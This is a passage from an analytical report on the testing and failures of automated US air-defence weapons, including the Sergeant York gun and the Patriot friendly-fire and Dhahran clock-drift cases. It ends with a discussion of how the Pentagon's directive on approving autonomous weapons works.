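
where $v$ is the object's speed toward the radar and $\lambda$ the radar's wavelength. Trees and hills produce almost no change, so the computer can discard them, but neither does the body of a helicopter that stays in one place. Only the rotor blades give it away. Officials familiar with the tests told European Stars and Stripes (1985) that the software never learned to separate hovering helicopters from the clutter around them.

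The Army meant the programme to be a model of fast, cheap procurement, and GAO's *Sergeant York* (1986) describes the arrangement. In January 1978 Ford Aerospace and General Dynamics each received a fixed-price contract to build prototypes from components that already worked in other weapons. The Army set 12 firm requirements and let the companies trade away any of 43 others to cut costs; Ford gave up night vision. Army officials visited each company for two days every three months and otherwise mostly stayed away. Charles Bernard, the Pentagon's director of land warfare programmes, recalled that when he asked the Army's manager in 1978 how the work was going, the manager had no idea.

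When the prototypes arrived in 1980, they were so immature that the Army cancelled a planned 30-day demonstration and started the competitive tests late. By Washington Monthly's count, Ford's gun scored nine hits, all on helicopters and none on drone aeroplanes, while its rival's scored 19. The Army still chose Ford's gun. GAO did not dispute that preference, but thought it might have been wiser to let both companies continue developing their guns before choosing.

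Ford's contract of May 1981 gave the Army three yearly options to buy guns at fixed prices. The Army had to decide on each option by a set date, regardless of what the gun could do by then. If it waited for more tests, it would lose a good price, and GAO found that officials gave this too much weight. The Army bought 50 guns in 1982 and 96 in 1983, at target prices totalling $789 million. It planned to buy 614 in all, for about $4 billion.

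Between the two purchases, the Army's testers tried three times to show that a prototype was ready for production, then gave up and declared it unsuitable for testing. The Pentagon replied that constant trials had nearly worn out some of the prototype's parts and that it lacked features of the production model. GAO's *The Army Should Confirm Sergeant York Defense Gun's Reliability and Maintainability* (1983) urged the Army to establish whether the gun was reliable and maintainable before buying more.

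### The tests of 1984 and 1985

The first production gun arrived in March 1984, five months late. A senior Pentagon official refused to let the Army use its third contract option without a realistic operational test, and the Army held a limited one that July. According to Washington Monthly, the gun couldn't find its target, a drone helicopter, until the testers fitted the drone with four devices that strengthened its radar echo. The Army explained that Soviet attack helicopters were larger than the drone. An unnamed radar expert told the magazine that the devices did far more than make up for the difference in size. GAO called the results inconclusive because the conditions were unrealistic and there were too few trials.

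Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger then postponed further production and ordered a fuller series of tests, which cost $54 million. Testers first measured production guns against the contract. From April to June 1985, soldiers used the gun to defend a force in mock battles against aircraft. GAO gives these results:

| Measure | Required | Achieved |
|---|---:|---:|
| Contract specifications met, of those tested | 163 | 141 |
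| Hours between failures, power and actuation system | 260 | 36 |
| Hours between mission failures, whole gun | 37 | 21 |
| Share of time ready for use | 90% | 64% at best |
| Average repair time, in hours | 0.5 to 1 | 2 |

The gun met 87% of the specifications, but that figure gives a specification for a warning sound the same weight as one for detecting aircraft. If failures occur at a constant rate, a gun that averages 21 hours between them has a 32% chance of running for 24 hours without failing. Even at the required 37 hours, the chance would have been only 52%. The 64% figure leaves out time spent waiting for spare parts and paperwork. When the Army's own testers included those delays, they estimated that the gun would be ready a third of the time.

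The Army planned to judge the gun in mock battles by how many of the defended troops and vehicles survived. The gun would pass if losses to air attack were 27% to 36% lower than with the Vulcan, the gun it was meant to replace. There were only 51 valid trials, and conditions varied greatly between them. The Army centre that made the first evaluation instead used the more than 1,200 chances a Sergeant York had to engage an aircraft, and concluded that the gun was ineffective. Chances in the same trial share a crew, a landscape and the weather, so they provide less information than 1,200 independent ones would, but still more than 51 totals.

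The Army's operational test agency reexamined the trials, excluded those in which it judged the aircraft had posed no threat, and found that the gun met the standard. In its official evaluation on 22 August, the Army judged the gun significantly better than the Vulcan. The assessments seemed to GAO to become more favorable as they moved to higher levels. The Pentagon objected that the first evaluation had been a quick look and that the later ones used better data.

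DOT&E examined the same data. Its director, Jack Krings, concluded that the gun was "not operationally effective in adequately protecting friendly forces during simulated combat", as Time reported, and his office found it unsuitable because it broke down too often. This doesn't flatly contradict the Army, since the gun could be better than the Vulcan and still leave the tanks exposed. Krings's staff agreed that it was some improvement.

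### The fan and the reviewing stand

The two published stories that most people remember about the Sergeant York are "not necessarily true", according to *The Sergeant York gun* (Adam, 1987), an article in an engineering magazine. In one, the gun turned toward the reviewing stands during a demonstration at Fort Bliss on 4 February 1982, and senior officers ran for cover. In the other, its radar mistook a latrine fan for a helicopter's rotor.

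The fan story has somewhat more evidence behind it. Washington Monthly traces it to Michael Duffy of the trade paper Defense Week, and reports that Ford officials telephoned to ask him to write "building fan" or "exhaust fan" instead. If they did, they were objecting more to the mention of a latrine than to the claim that the gun had mistaken a fan for a target. The error is physically plausible, since a fan has moving blades but stays in place. But this is a second-hand report in a magazine that wanted the gun cancelled, and the story seems to have grown in retelling. By August 1985 the Los Angeles Times editorial *Shooting Down a Loser* was attributing a story about a wrong target to congressional investigators and placing it in "one recent test".

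Documented evidence shows that the gun failed two specifications for correctly identifying certain incoming objects, and the details were classified. So it did have trouble recognising targets, but the finding does not involve a latrine. The stories probably did the programme some damage whether or not they were true. Hinds (1995), in *The Avenger and SGT York*, lists media support among the things such a programme needs to succeed.

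### Two kilometres out of range

The Army's best defence was that the test had changed. It had asked for a gun with a range of about four kilometres. Before it chose a contractor, reports from the war in Afghanistan described a Soviet helicopter that could hover six kilometres away and fire guided missiles. James Ambrose, the Army's under secretary and a former vice president of Ford Aerospace, told European Stars and Stripes that the Army had tried its best to point out that a four-kilometre gun can't hit anything at six. The Army also argued that Soviet pilots would seldom manage such shots in Europe because of the low cloud and rolling hills. Pentagon officials overruled the Army. In the 1985 mock battles, the pilots playing the Soviets hovered out of range and destroyed the force the gun was defending.

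This was hard on Ford, which had promised to meet a specification, not to defeat whatever the Soviet Union built next. Its unusually broad warranty covered design faults, but only as measured against the contract. For the soldiers in the tanks, though, the right standard was the helicopter they would actually face, as the panel's staff had recommended in 1970. Distance also can't explain the breakdowns, slow repairs or trouble with clutter. A gun that was ready 64% of the time would have been a poor defence even against helicopters at three kilometres.

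The requirements had made the gun complicated. By several estimates, the automated controls for shooting at long range and in bad weather added as much as $2 million to the gun's $6.5 million price. The leader of the original DIVAD team said afterwards that he would probably choose a simpler gun and give up "that last 5 percent", but he doubted anyone would fund it.

### What the cancellation cost

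Weinberger cancelled the programme on 27 August 1985, after Ford had delivered 64 guns. He put the cost at $1.8 billion. Many later accounts repeat that figure, but the official in charge of ending the contracts didn't know where it came from. The Army had spent $1.2 billion by the time of the cancellation. After three and a half years of settling claims, the final cost to taxpayers was $1.445 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times article *U.S., Ford Sign Settlement on Sgt. York Program* (1989).

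Five days before the cancellation, the Army told Weinberger that it could have 263 guns for another $200 million because suppliers had already made most of the parts. The Los Angeles Times' *Abrupt Halt to Sgt. York Pact Called Costly* (1986) suggests that the Army was right about the money, and the final bill supports this, since stopping cost about $245 million more. But the guns would also have needed nearly 800 crew members, plus mechanics and spare parts, for as long as the Army kept them. Weinberger was comparing the gun with the $3 billion he said he would save by not completing the programme.

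Ford said it had supported the gun fully. Sources close to the company told the Los Angeles Times that, just before the cancellation, Ford had expected to lose more than $200 million on the programme. Another source called that figure greatly exaggerated. Maloney, by then retired, thought Ford would have lost heavily if the Army had used its third option, and noted that the company would have been responsible for fixing several hardware faults.

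DOT&E's share of the credit for the $3 billion saving is uncertain. Its report gave Weinberger an independent reading of the data, which he accepted over the Army's. But an Army test centre had also found the gun ineffective. Congress had released money for more guns only on condition that Weinberger certify that the gun met its contract specifications, and he could hardly have done so with 22 unmet. The contract tests alone might have ended the programme. DOT&E also came too late to prevent most of the spending, because the Army had decided on production before the 1983 law passed. Even now, the law's requirement applies only to full production, not to the first small batches.

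### Does testing cause delay?

The Army planned to get the Sergeant York to the troops in six and a half years, partly by postponing much of the testing. By the time the programme was cancelled, the Army expected it to take ten. The extra tests of 1984 and 1985 caused some of the delay, but 18 months of it came from the budget for 1981, when the programme lost its first production money partly because the postponed testing had left the Army with so little information to justify the request.

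A similar strategy worked for the Multiple Launch Rocket System, an artillery weapon that reached the troops in just over six years, only four months late. GAO points out that it was much simpler than the Sergeant York, with no radar and no moving targets to find. Its schedule also included an operational test before full production, unlike the Sergeant York's original plan.

Programme managers have complained ever since that DOT&E slows weapons down, and this was the main justification for the staff cuts of 2025. In 2011 the Pentagon's own acquisition chief commissioned a study of the complaint, which found no significant evidence that testers typically add unplanned cost or time. For *DOD Operational Testing* (2015), GAO asked the services which programmes had had serious disputes with the office. They named 42 of the 454 it had overseen in five years, or 9%. GAO examined ten of the worst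 disputes and found that DOT&E had valid concerns in all of them. Three of these disputes had considerable actual or potential effects on cost or schedule. Two, over the F-35 fighter and a new version of a Navy destroyer, involved hundreds of millions of dollars in extra costs. The third was about whether the Navy could put off testing how well its new aircraft carrier would survive an attack.

The services had good reason to report their grievances, so the true number of open disputes is probably not much higher than 42. But the count leaves out cases where programme managers gave in without an argument, and the time they set aside for tests from the start. There is also no comparable group of major programmes without DOT&E oversight. It is also hard to tell which delays testing caused. If a test reveals a fault that takes a year to repair, the schedule slips after the test, but the fault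 was there already. DOT&E's annual report for 2015 lists 48 programmes with significant problems in early testing, though the office has an interest in showing that it finds problems.

Frank Kendall ran Pentagon acquisition from 2012 to 2017, so he was responsible for many of the programmes under test. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* (2025), he said the office added value but was burdensome, and that some reduction in its scope might make sense because its work had expanded over the years. GAO's findings don't rule that out, because DOT&E could be right in all ten disputes and still ask more of the other programmes than is necessary.

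## Patriot air defence in 1991 and 2003

The US Army was fielding the Patriot missile system while the Sergeant York gun was failing its tests. The Patriot is a larger air defence weapon that stayed in service and can do far more by itself. Its computer can detect an aircraft or missile, classify it and launch an interceptor without anyone pressing a button. In 1991 the computer failed to track an Iraqi missile that went on to kill 28 American soldiers. In 2003 it twice reported enemy missiles that weren't there, and Patriot interceptors killed three friendly airmen.

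### What the crew leaves to the computer

A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and usually eight launchers. The computer classifies an object as, for example, an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes on radar transmitters. It uses the object's flight path and its reply to an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, which friendly aircraft answer with a code. The computer then ranks the threats. After a launch, the radar tracks both the interceptor and its target, and the computer sends steering commands to the interceptor.

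Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for shooting down Soviet nuclear missiles. Safeguard would have worked at the edge of space during a nuclear war, when a false alarm would have mattered relatively little. Patriot works lower down, among friendly aircraft. Hawley, an Army psychologist, took part in studies of Patriot before it entered service in 1984. The studies indicated that its automatic logic was too "brittle", meaning unreliable in unusual or ambiguous situations, and the Army initially instructed crews not to use the automatic mode. That mode also gave operators few chances to influence a decision partway through.

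The Army changed its mind because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to approve each step. Patriot was designed to fight aircraft. The Army added a limited defence against ballistic missiles with new software in 1988, then developed a faster fuze and a warhead with larger fragments. When Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the Army had three of the improved missiles, and no Patriot could engage the Al-Hussein, Iraq's faster, longer-range version of the Soviet Scud. *Operation Desert Storm* (Davis, 1992), a GAO director's testimony to Congress, reports that the Army and its contractors adapted the software in less than a week. By the end of January 1991 they had sent about 600 improved missiles to the region.

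### From 41 interceptions to four

On 15 February 1991 President George H. W. Bush told workers at Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, that the system had intercepted 41 of 42 Scuds (quoted in the Christian Science Monitor's *New US House Committee Report Will Say Patriot Missile Failed*, 1992). The official success rate fell from 96% in March 1991 to 69% in May and 59% in April 1992, according to *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999). GAO, Israeli officials, and Theodore Postol and George Lewis of MIT all reached much lower figures, partly because they counted different things.

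| Who counted | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---:|
| Army, April 1992 | Warhead destroyed, disabled or diverted | 59% of about 44 engagements |
| Army, "high confidence" cases | Warhead destroyed or disabled | 25% |
| GAO, September 1992 | Strong evidence of a destroyed or disabled warhead | 9% |
| Israeli officials | Scud intercepted over Israel | At most 1 of about 16 |
| Postol, April 1992 | Patriot not seen on video to miss by hundreds of metres | 2 to 4 of about 25 attempts |

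The Army's definition was reasonable, since people in a city don't care whether a defender destroys a warhead or pushes it into the desert. But it was hard to find out what had happened. Patriot's computer recorded a "probable kill" when an interceptor detonated where the computer had calculated the target would be. The House Committee on Government Operations' *Performance of the Patriot Missile System* explains that the interceptor's fuze could go off at up to six times the distance at which its warhead was likely to work. The Al-Hussein also tended to break up as it fell, leaving its warhead among pieces of fuel tank. The committee found that crews had launched at least 45% of their 158 Patriots at debris or false targets.

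Evidence from the ground was no better. One Army report assumed that Patriot had destroyed a warhead unless somebody found damage from it, although some units never looked. A single engineer did the fieldwork in Saudi Arabia, in two visits of 5 and 19 days, and often reached a crater after others had filled it in. Davis describes a photograph of a fuel tank labelled as a disabled Scud warhead. In a second document, operators at times reported destroying more warheads than the number of missiles Iraq had launched. The officer who compiled that document told GAO that he had never meant it as an analysis of performance.

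The Army withdrew that analysis and did another. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) examined the cases in which the Army was most confident, about 11 of the 44. It found strong evidence of success in about four, such as a recovered Scud with holes from Patriot fragments. The House committee concluded that there was a strong case that Patriots had hit only 9% of the warheads, though it allowed that the true figure might be higher. This conclusion goes further than GAO's. The 9% is the share of the 44 cases in which the Army could document a success well. It doesn't measure how often Patriots succeeded, because a Patriot could have destroyed a warhead over empty desert without anyone collecting the evidence.

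Postol and Lewis used television footage instead. A video camera records 30 frames a second, and a Scud falling at 2 kilometres per second moves about 67 metres between frames. A Patriot warhead had to explode within about 5 to 10 metres. Peter Zimmerman, a physicist who testified to the committee, objected that a Scud would always have moved on by the time the camera recorded the explosion, so a hit would look like a late miss. He was right about the delay, but it can account for only one frame's travel. Postol and Lewis counted a clear miss only when the gap was at least three times that distance, which leaves a true miss of at least

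$$(3-1) \times 67 \approx 130 \text{ metres}$$

Filming from an angle doesn't rescue the objection, because it shortens the gap and the distance between frames in the same proportion.

Another witness, Charles Zraket, thought the lack of catastrophic damage in the cities showed that something had stopped the Scuds. But Iraq had cut the warhead to about 300 kilograms to extend the missile's range, and the committee found that some Scuds nobody had fired at also broke up and landed as duds. Sullivan and colleagues, who began their work as a panel of the American Physical Society, judged the objections to the video analysis largely unconvincing. The videos covered only some of the engagements, mostly near the hotels where reporters stayed, so they can't give an exact success rate, but they make the Army's figure of 59% very hard to believe.

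The Army could have avoided much of this argument. Portable data recorders were available, but American commanders didn't use them because they feared the recorders would shut the system down. The Israelis attached some to their Patriots, and the data showed a fault that nobody had been looking for.

### A third of a second at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991 a Scud struck an Army barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 Americans. Alpha Battery, which was protecting the nearby air base, never engaged it. The battery had been running for more than 100 hours, and GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traces the failure to the battery's clock.

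When the radar detects something that might be a Scud, the computer predicts where the object should appear next and examines only that part of the sky, called the range gate. If it finds an object there, it confirms that the object is a Scud and tracks it.

The clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, and the computer had to convert the count into seconds. A tenth has no exact form in binary, just as a third has none in decimals. Patriot's 24-bit registers cut the number short. Keeping 23 binary places after the point reproduces GAO's figures, with an error per tick of

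$$0.1 - \frac{838{,}860}{2^{23}} \approx 0.000000095 \text{ seconds}$$

A hundred hours contain 3.6 million ticks, so the error grew to

$$3{,}600{,}000 \times 0.0000000954 \approx 0.34 \text{ seconds}$$

At the Scud's speed of about 2,000 metres per second, this moved the range gate 687 metres. (If both times in the prediction had carried the same error, subtracting one from the other would have nearly cancelled it. The software must therefore have been mixing the drifting time with a more accurate one.)

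The designers had expected Patriot to face Soviet aircraft in Europe and to move every few hours to avoid detection. Four hours of drift would displace the gate by only about 9 metres for an aircraft at 1,500 mph, so a test that followed this pattern of use would have shown nothing wrong. In Saudi Arabia and Israel, the batteries stayed in fixed positions and ran for days, against targets three times as fast. The Army ran an endurance test after the war.

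It did have a warning. On 11 February the Patriot Project Office received Israeli data showing that the gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours. The system would lose a Scud at 50%, and the shift grew in proportion to time, so the limit was

$$8 \times \frac{50}{20} = 20 \text{ hours}$$

By 100 hours the shift was 250%. Nobody in the project office did this calculation. Officials thought the Israelis were unusual in running their systems for so long, but they corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February. Five days later they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. Switching the system off and on would have reset the clock in 60 to 90 seconds. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

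The project office responded more quickly than the Bureau of Ordnance had in 1942, accepting its users' data and writing a correction within five days. But in the meantime, the crews weren't told how many hours they could safely run the system before restarting it. Knowing this might not have saved the soldiers, since a battery with an accurate clock might well have fired at the Scud and missed.

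### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

The Army was very pleased with Patriot after the 1991 war. But crews had described near misses with friendly aircraft when the system was in automatic mode, and in 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning about operators who supervise automated systems without understanding their limits. He says his warning had no effect. Over the next decade, the Army gave Patriot crews less training and staffed them with less experienced people.

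When the United States and its allies invaded Iraq in March 2003, Patriot was better at shooting down missiles than it had been in 1991. The Pentagon's Defense Science Board (2005), a panel of outside advisers, found that Patriot had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, with eight successes and one probable success. These missiles were slower than the Al-Hussein and didn't break up, but better sensor records made the result far more credible than the claims made in 1991.

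The same sky held 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. Patriot shot down two of them, or one in 20,500, which sounds like a tiny error rate. But with so few enemy missiles about, the share of its engagements that hit friendly aircraft was

$$\frac{2}{2+9} \approx 18\%$$

For that share to fall to 1% in the same traffic, Patriot could mistakenly shoot down no more than about one flight in 450,000. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 1.35 million test flights without an error, by the rule of three. Testers can't run that many, so safety has to depend partly on other protections, such as IFF, safe routes and people who question the computer.

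#### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. Kuwaiti time on 23 March, a British Tornado returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait had just begun to descend when a Patriot interceptor struck it at about 18,000 feet, killing the pilot and navigator. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry.

The Patriot crew's display showed a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The programmed criteria for such a missile were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide, and the descending Tornado met them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

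The Patriot crew sent an IFF query and got no answer. The Tornado's IFF had passed a check on the ground but had probably lost power afterwards, without a warning in the cockpit. The battery also lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted type of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry listed the missing codes as a contributory factor, although they wouldn't have helped if the power failure had disabled the Tornado's whole IFF system.

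Other information might have made the crew doubt the display, but their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and they could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They had about a minute to decide. They had been trained to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, with little time spent on false alarms. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

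The crew broke no rules when they shot down the Tornado, because their orders allowed them to fire in self-defence. They launched the missile themselves, but their approval was a weak safeguard because nearly everything they knew about the aircraft came from the machine they were supposed to be checking.

#### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted another check before any launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode but had crews put the launchers on standby, so the system couldn't fire until someone made them ready.

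In early April 2003 a Patriot battery's radar picked up interference, which the computer reported as a ballistic missile. The officer directing the battalion's air defence ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the officer only wanted them prepared. But the batteries were in automatic mode, which he either did not know or had forgotten, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor switched on its own seeker near where the reported missile should have been, found a US Navy F/A-18 there and hit it. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* names the pilot who died as Lieutenant Nathan White.

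The precaution had turned the order into a command to fire, though its wording was the same, and a mistake could now be corrected only while the interceptor was in the air. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not stopping the engagement. Hawley considers this unfair and thinks the board was judging with hindsight.

In a third incident, a Patriot battery mistakenly tracked another American fighter, and the pilot responded by bombing a Patriot radar, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*. The Defense Science Board says the aircrew believed they were attacking an enemy battery.

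### How much of it was misplaced trust

Hawley's explanation is that the Army trusted the automation naively and trained its crews to do the same. A general at the Army's air defence centre described the operators' job to him as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". People are bad at watching a screen for hours when nothing happens, and when something does happen, they need time to work out what is going on. Fixed drills don't prepare them for cases the computer gets wrong. Hawley argues that a system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic, whatever mode it's in. American rules already required "positive human control", but he says officials considered the requirement met as long as somebody was sitting at the console.

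The Defense Science Board first criticised the encrypted IFF, which had "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises. The board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Its second criticism was that Patriot batteries received little information from other radars. Its third was that the system operated mainly automatically and crews were trained to trust the software, an approach the board thought suited to heavy missile attacks but not to a sky full of friendly aircraft. *Machine Failing* (2024), which uses the 2003 shootdowns as one of four cases, looks for earlier causes in the way the armed forces acquire and develop software.

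The accounts are compatible but imply different fixes. A working IFF would have saved the Tornado even with the same crew, since the British inquiry says a reply would have prevented the classification. It's less clear that IFF would have saved the F/A-18, because the computer had tracked a missile that didn't exist. In that case, the crews and their commander needed to understand what the machine would do next. Hawley had a stake in the argument, because he had warned about this kind of error 11 years earlier. He admits that his field is good at predicting the kinds of error but not how many there will be or when.

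The crews also had a reason to trust the computer, because if the symbol had been right, a crew that waited might have died. They had no way to tell which warnings to doubt, and teaching them to doubt every warning would have made Patriot safer for pilots but less useful against the nine real missiles.

### What changed after 2003

The Air Force at first withdrew almost all trust in Patriot. It barred units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive before permission can be given, so the order left Patriot largely unable to defend against them. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles for it to stop, so the restriction harmed no one. Similar limits were still in force in 2017.

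The Army later added more checks before a launch and used cases like those of 2003 to teach crews how to question the computer's classifications. Hawley writes that perhaps the most important change was the acceptance that the system can be wrong. But he found that the Army hadn't lengthened training much and still moved people to other jobs before they became experts. When operational tests departed from the script, crews still made mistakes like those of 2003.

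Britain's recommendations were mostly about aircraft. It recommended that every crew check its IFF with a controller after take-off, and that the Tornado have a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure.

Testing of Patriot's software became much slower than in the rush of 1990. DOT&E records that a test of one new version with soldiers began in May 2012 and ended in January 2013 with a second regression test. Eight months is a long wait if a war has just revealed a fault, but it gives testers a chance to find out what else a correction has changed.

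### Friendly aircraft shot down since 2024

Most of the recent friendly-fire cases have little to do with automatic air defence. On 2 March 2026, during the war with Iran, three American F-15Es were shot down over Kuwait, and all six crew members ejected safely. DefenseMirror's *Kuwaiti Air Defense Shoots Down Three U.S. F-15E Jets in “Friendly Fire”* reproduces the first US statement, which blamed Kuwaiti air defences. Air Data News' *Kuwaiti F/A-18 suspected in shootdown of three USAF F-15E jets over Kuwait* describes preliminary findings that point instead to a single Kuwaiti fighter that fired three missiles. Toropin's *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (2026) reports that an American aircraft shot down a US F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026. Neither account attributes the mistake to automation. The loss of a Ukrainian F-16 in August 2024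 may be a closer parallel, because Ukraine investigated whether one of its own Patriots had hit it.

Automation contributed to a friendly-fire incident on 22 December 2024, when the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired at two F/A-18s returning to the carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. The first jet's crew ejected before the missile hit. The second missile passed within one or two aircraft lengths of its target. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* reports that the ship also targeted a third jet but did not fire.

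The ship's crew had mistaken the first jet for a cruise missile like those Yemen's Houthi forces had launched at the fleet that night. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports the investigators' findings that the ship's IFF had failed repeatedly during the deployment and that its data link with other ships and aircraft was unreliable. The watch crew did not know the IFF wasn't working, so they could not allow for that when judging what was on their screens. The Navy later found that an IFF problem linked to software in Aegis, the ship's automated combat system, also affected other ships.

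But Aegis fired only after the captain decided to shoot, and the investigators found his decision wrong given all the information available to him. The U.S. Navy also blames a lack of joint training. *Gettysburg* had operated with the carrier's group on only seven of the previous 45 days and took no part in planning that day's air strikes. The Navy relieved the captain about a month later and has since spent more than $55 million correcting the software.

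## Who may approve an autonomous weapon today

The US Army could probably introduce Patriot's automatic mode today without approval from the Pentagon's top officials, even though that mode contributed to the loss of the F/A-18 in 2003. Directive 3000.09, the Defense Department's policy on autonomous weapons, requires those officials to approve some such weapons but exempts others, including most missile defences. Ashton Carter, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, issued the directive in November 2012, and the current version dates from January 2023. President Trump ordered a new version in June 2026, but the Pentagon had apparently not published it by early December.

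### Who selects the target

Under the Department of Defense's current *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a weapon is autonomous if it can choose and attack targets by itself after a crew switches it on, even if an operator is watching and can stop it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that this definition depends on the operator's role, not the weapon's sophistication.

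A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. It may find them, track them and steer toward them by itself. The category includes missiles that lock on after launch, as long as the crew's tactics "maximize the probability" that only the chosen targets will be in the seeker's view when it switches on. The homing torpedo FIDO would fit, since crews dropped it where they had just seen a submarine dive. The anti-ship Tomahawk might count as semi-autonomous if a crew fired it at a known cruiser in empty sea, but not if they fired it at a stretch of water where some enemy ship was likely to be. The directive sets no minimum probability, and in the 1980s simulation only 12% of Tomahawks hit the intended ship.

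Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) complains that the Pentagon hasn't made clear how narrow a "specific target group" must be. The directive's glossary does settle part of this, because it excludes general classes of target and even a particular model of tank. But the article also gives a more difficult example. A brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. It isn't clear whether drones that then hunt for single tanks are still attacking the group the commander selected. A tank moving at 20 kilometres per hour could by then be anywhere in a circle of

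$$\pi \left(20 \times \tfrac{1}{3}\right)^2 \approx 140 \text{ square kilometres}$$

and other vehicles may be in the same area.

### Weapons that need no senior approval

The directive doesn't cover cyber weapons, mines, unarmed vehicles or munitions that an operator guides by hand. Among the weapons it does cover, four kinds need no senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously
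- supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people on board, against equipment such as missiles in attacks that are very fast or very large
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles against equipment
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment

Patriot in automatic mode fits the exemption for defending bases, which allows for attacks too fast for a person to approve each shot. The exemption relies on effective supervision, but in 2003 the officer supervising the batteries either didn't know or had forgotten what mode they were in. It also applies regardless of how many friendly aircraft are in the same sky, though that number largely determined how dangerous Patriot's errors were. Exempt weapons still need testing and legal review, and the Pentagon's acquisition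 rules are supposed to require a written record of why the exemption applies.

The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends on how the military intends to use them, so it can include weapons capable of more autonomy. Just Security's example is the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril. It can recognise and track targets and coordinate attacks with other drones, but in 2023 Anduril's chief executive said an operator must approve each attack. Commanders may not use or modify such a drone to attack on its own without senior approval. The only difference between a weapon that needs this approval and one that doesn't may therefore be a software setting and an order not to change it.

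### Two reviews

All other autonomous weapons need three signatures before formal development and three more before fielding.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | Under Secretary for Policy; Under Secretary for Research and Engineering; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under Secretary for Policy; Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
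| Evidence on performance | Plans for realistic tests | Results of realistic tests |
| Human judgment | A design that allows it | A demonstration with the actual controls, training and doctrine |
| Legal review | Preliminary | Complete |

The officials must also verify that the weapon will finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended or, if it can't, will stop or ask for instructions. Before the weapon is fielded, they check that somebody is monitoring for changes in its surroundings or data that could make it fail.

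Engineers can do a good deal of work on a weapon before anyone has to approve it, because formal development starts only after the preliminary design. But fielding includes putting a prototype into operational use, so a service can't avoid the review by calling a weapon experimental when it sends it into combat.

The directive's main standard is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service, this requires people to decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but not to control it by hand. An American white paper from 2018 calls "appropriate" a flexible term because the right level varies with the weapon and the situation. That flexibility is reasonable, but it means two sets of officials could reach opposite decisions on the same weapon while both following the directive.

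At each stage, one of the three officials runs a part of the Pentagon that develops or buys weapons, and none of the three is a tester. DOT&E, the test office Congress created in 1983, approves the operational test plans of major programmes and has a representative on the working group that advises the officials.

In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four officials can ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the senior review. The waiver clause doesn't mention the directive's separate requirements for testing and legal review, so these should still apply. But under a waiver, the officials who would normally check that the service had met them don't have to sign. Congress responded to this risk by requiring the Pentagon, in the defence act for fiscal year 2026, to notify it of any waiver.

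### Testing again after a change

Once a weapon has passed its initial operational test, any change requires new tests to make sure that critical safety features still work. DOT&E can order separate tests for each new or revised "operating state", and a change in how the weapon moves between states may require another operational test of the whole system.

The Congressional Research Service gives machine learning as an example of what could trigger these tests. The directive doesn't name machine learning in this rule, and the wording about states suits conventional software better. Engineers can list the states of a conventional weapon, such as searching, tracking and attacking. Retraining a neural network could leave that list unchanged but alter which objects the network misidentifies as tanks. Testers would have to find this through the general duty to test changes, because there would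 be no new state to trigger a test.

A modified weapon also needs a new senior review if its algorithms, targets, environment or missions "substantially differ" from what the officials approved. The directive sets no threshold for a substantial difference. For a retrained network, the number of altered values would be a poor guide, because a small adjustment can change the network's behaviour in an important situation, while a large one can have little effect.

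Before fielding, testers must also show that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct faults. The Patriot battery at Dhahran needed exactly this in 1991. But each quick correction needs evidence of its own. Showing 95% reliability with 95% confidence takes 59 trials without a failure, so a team that updated its software every week and repeated the test each time would need

$$59 \times 52 = 3{,}068$$

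trials a year. The directive calls for simulation and other automated tools whenever feasible, and a weapon that changed this often would have to rely on them for nearly all its evidence.

### What the Pentagon has approved

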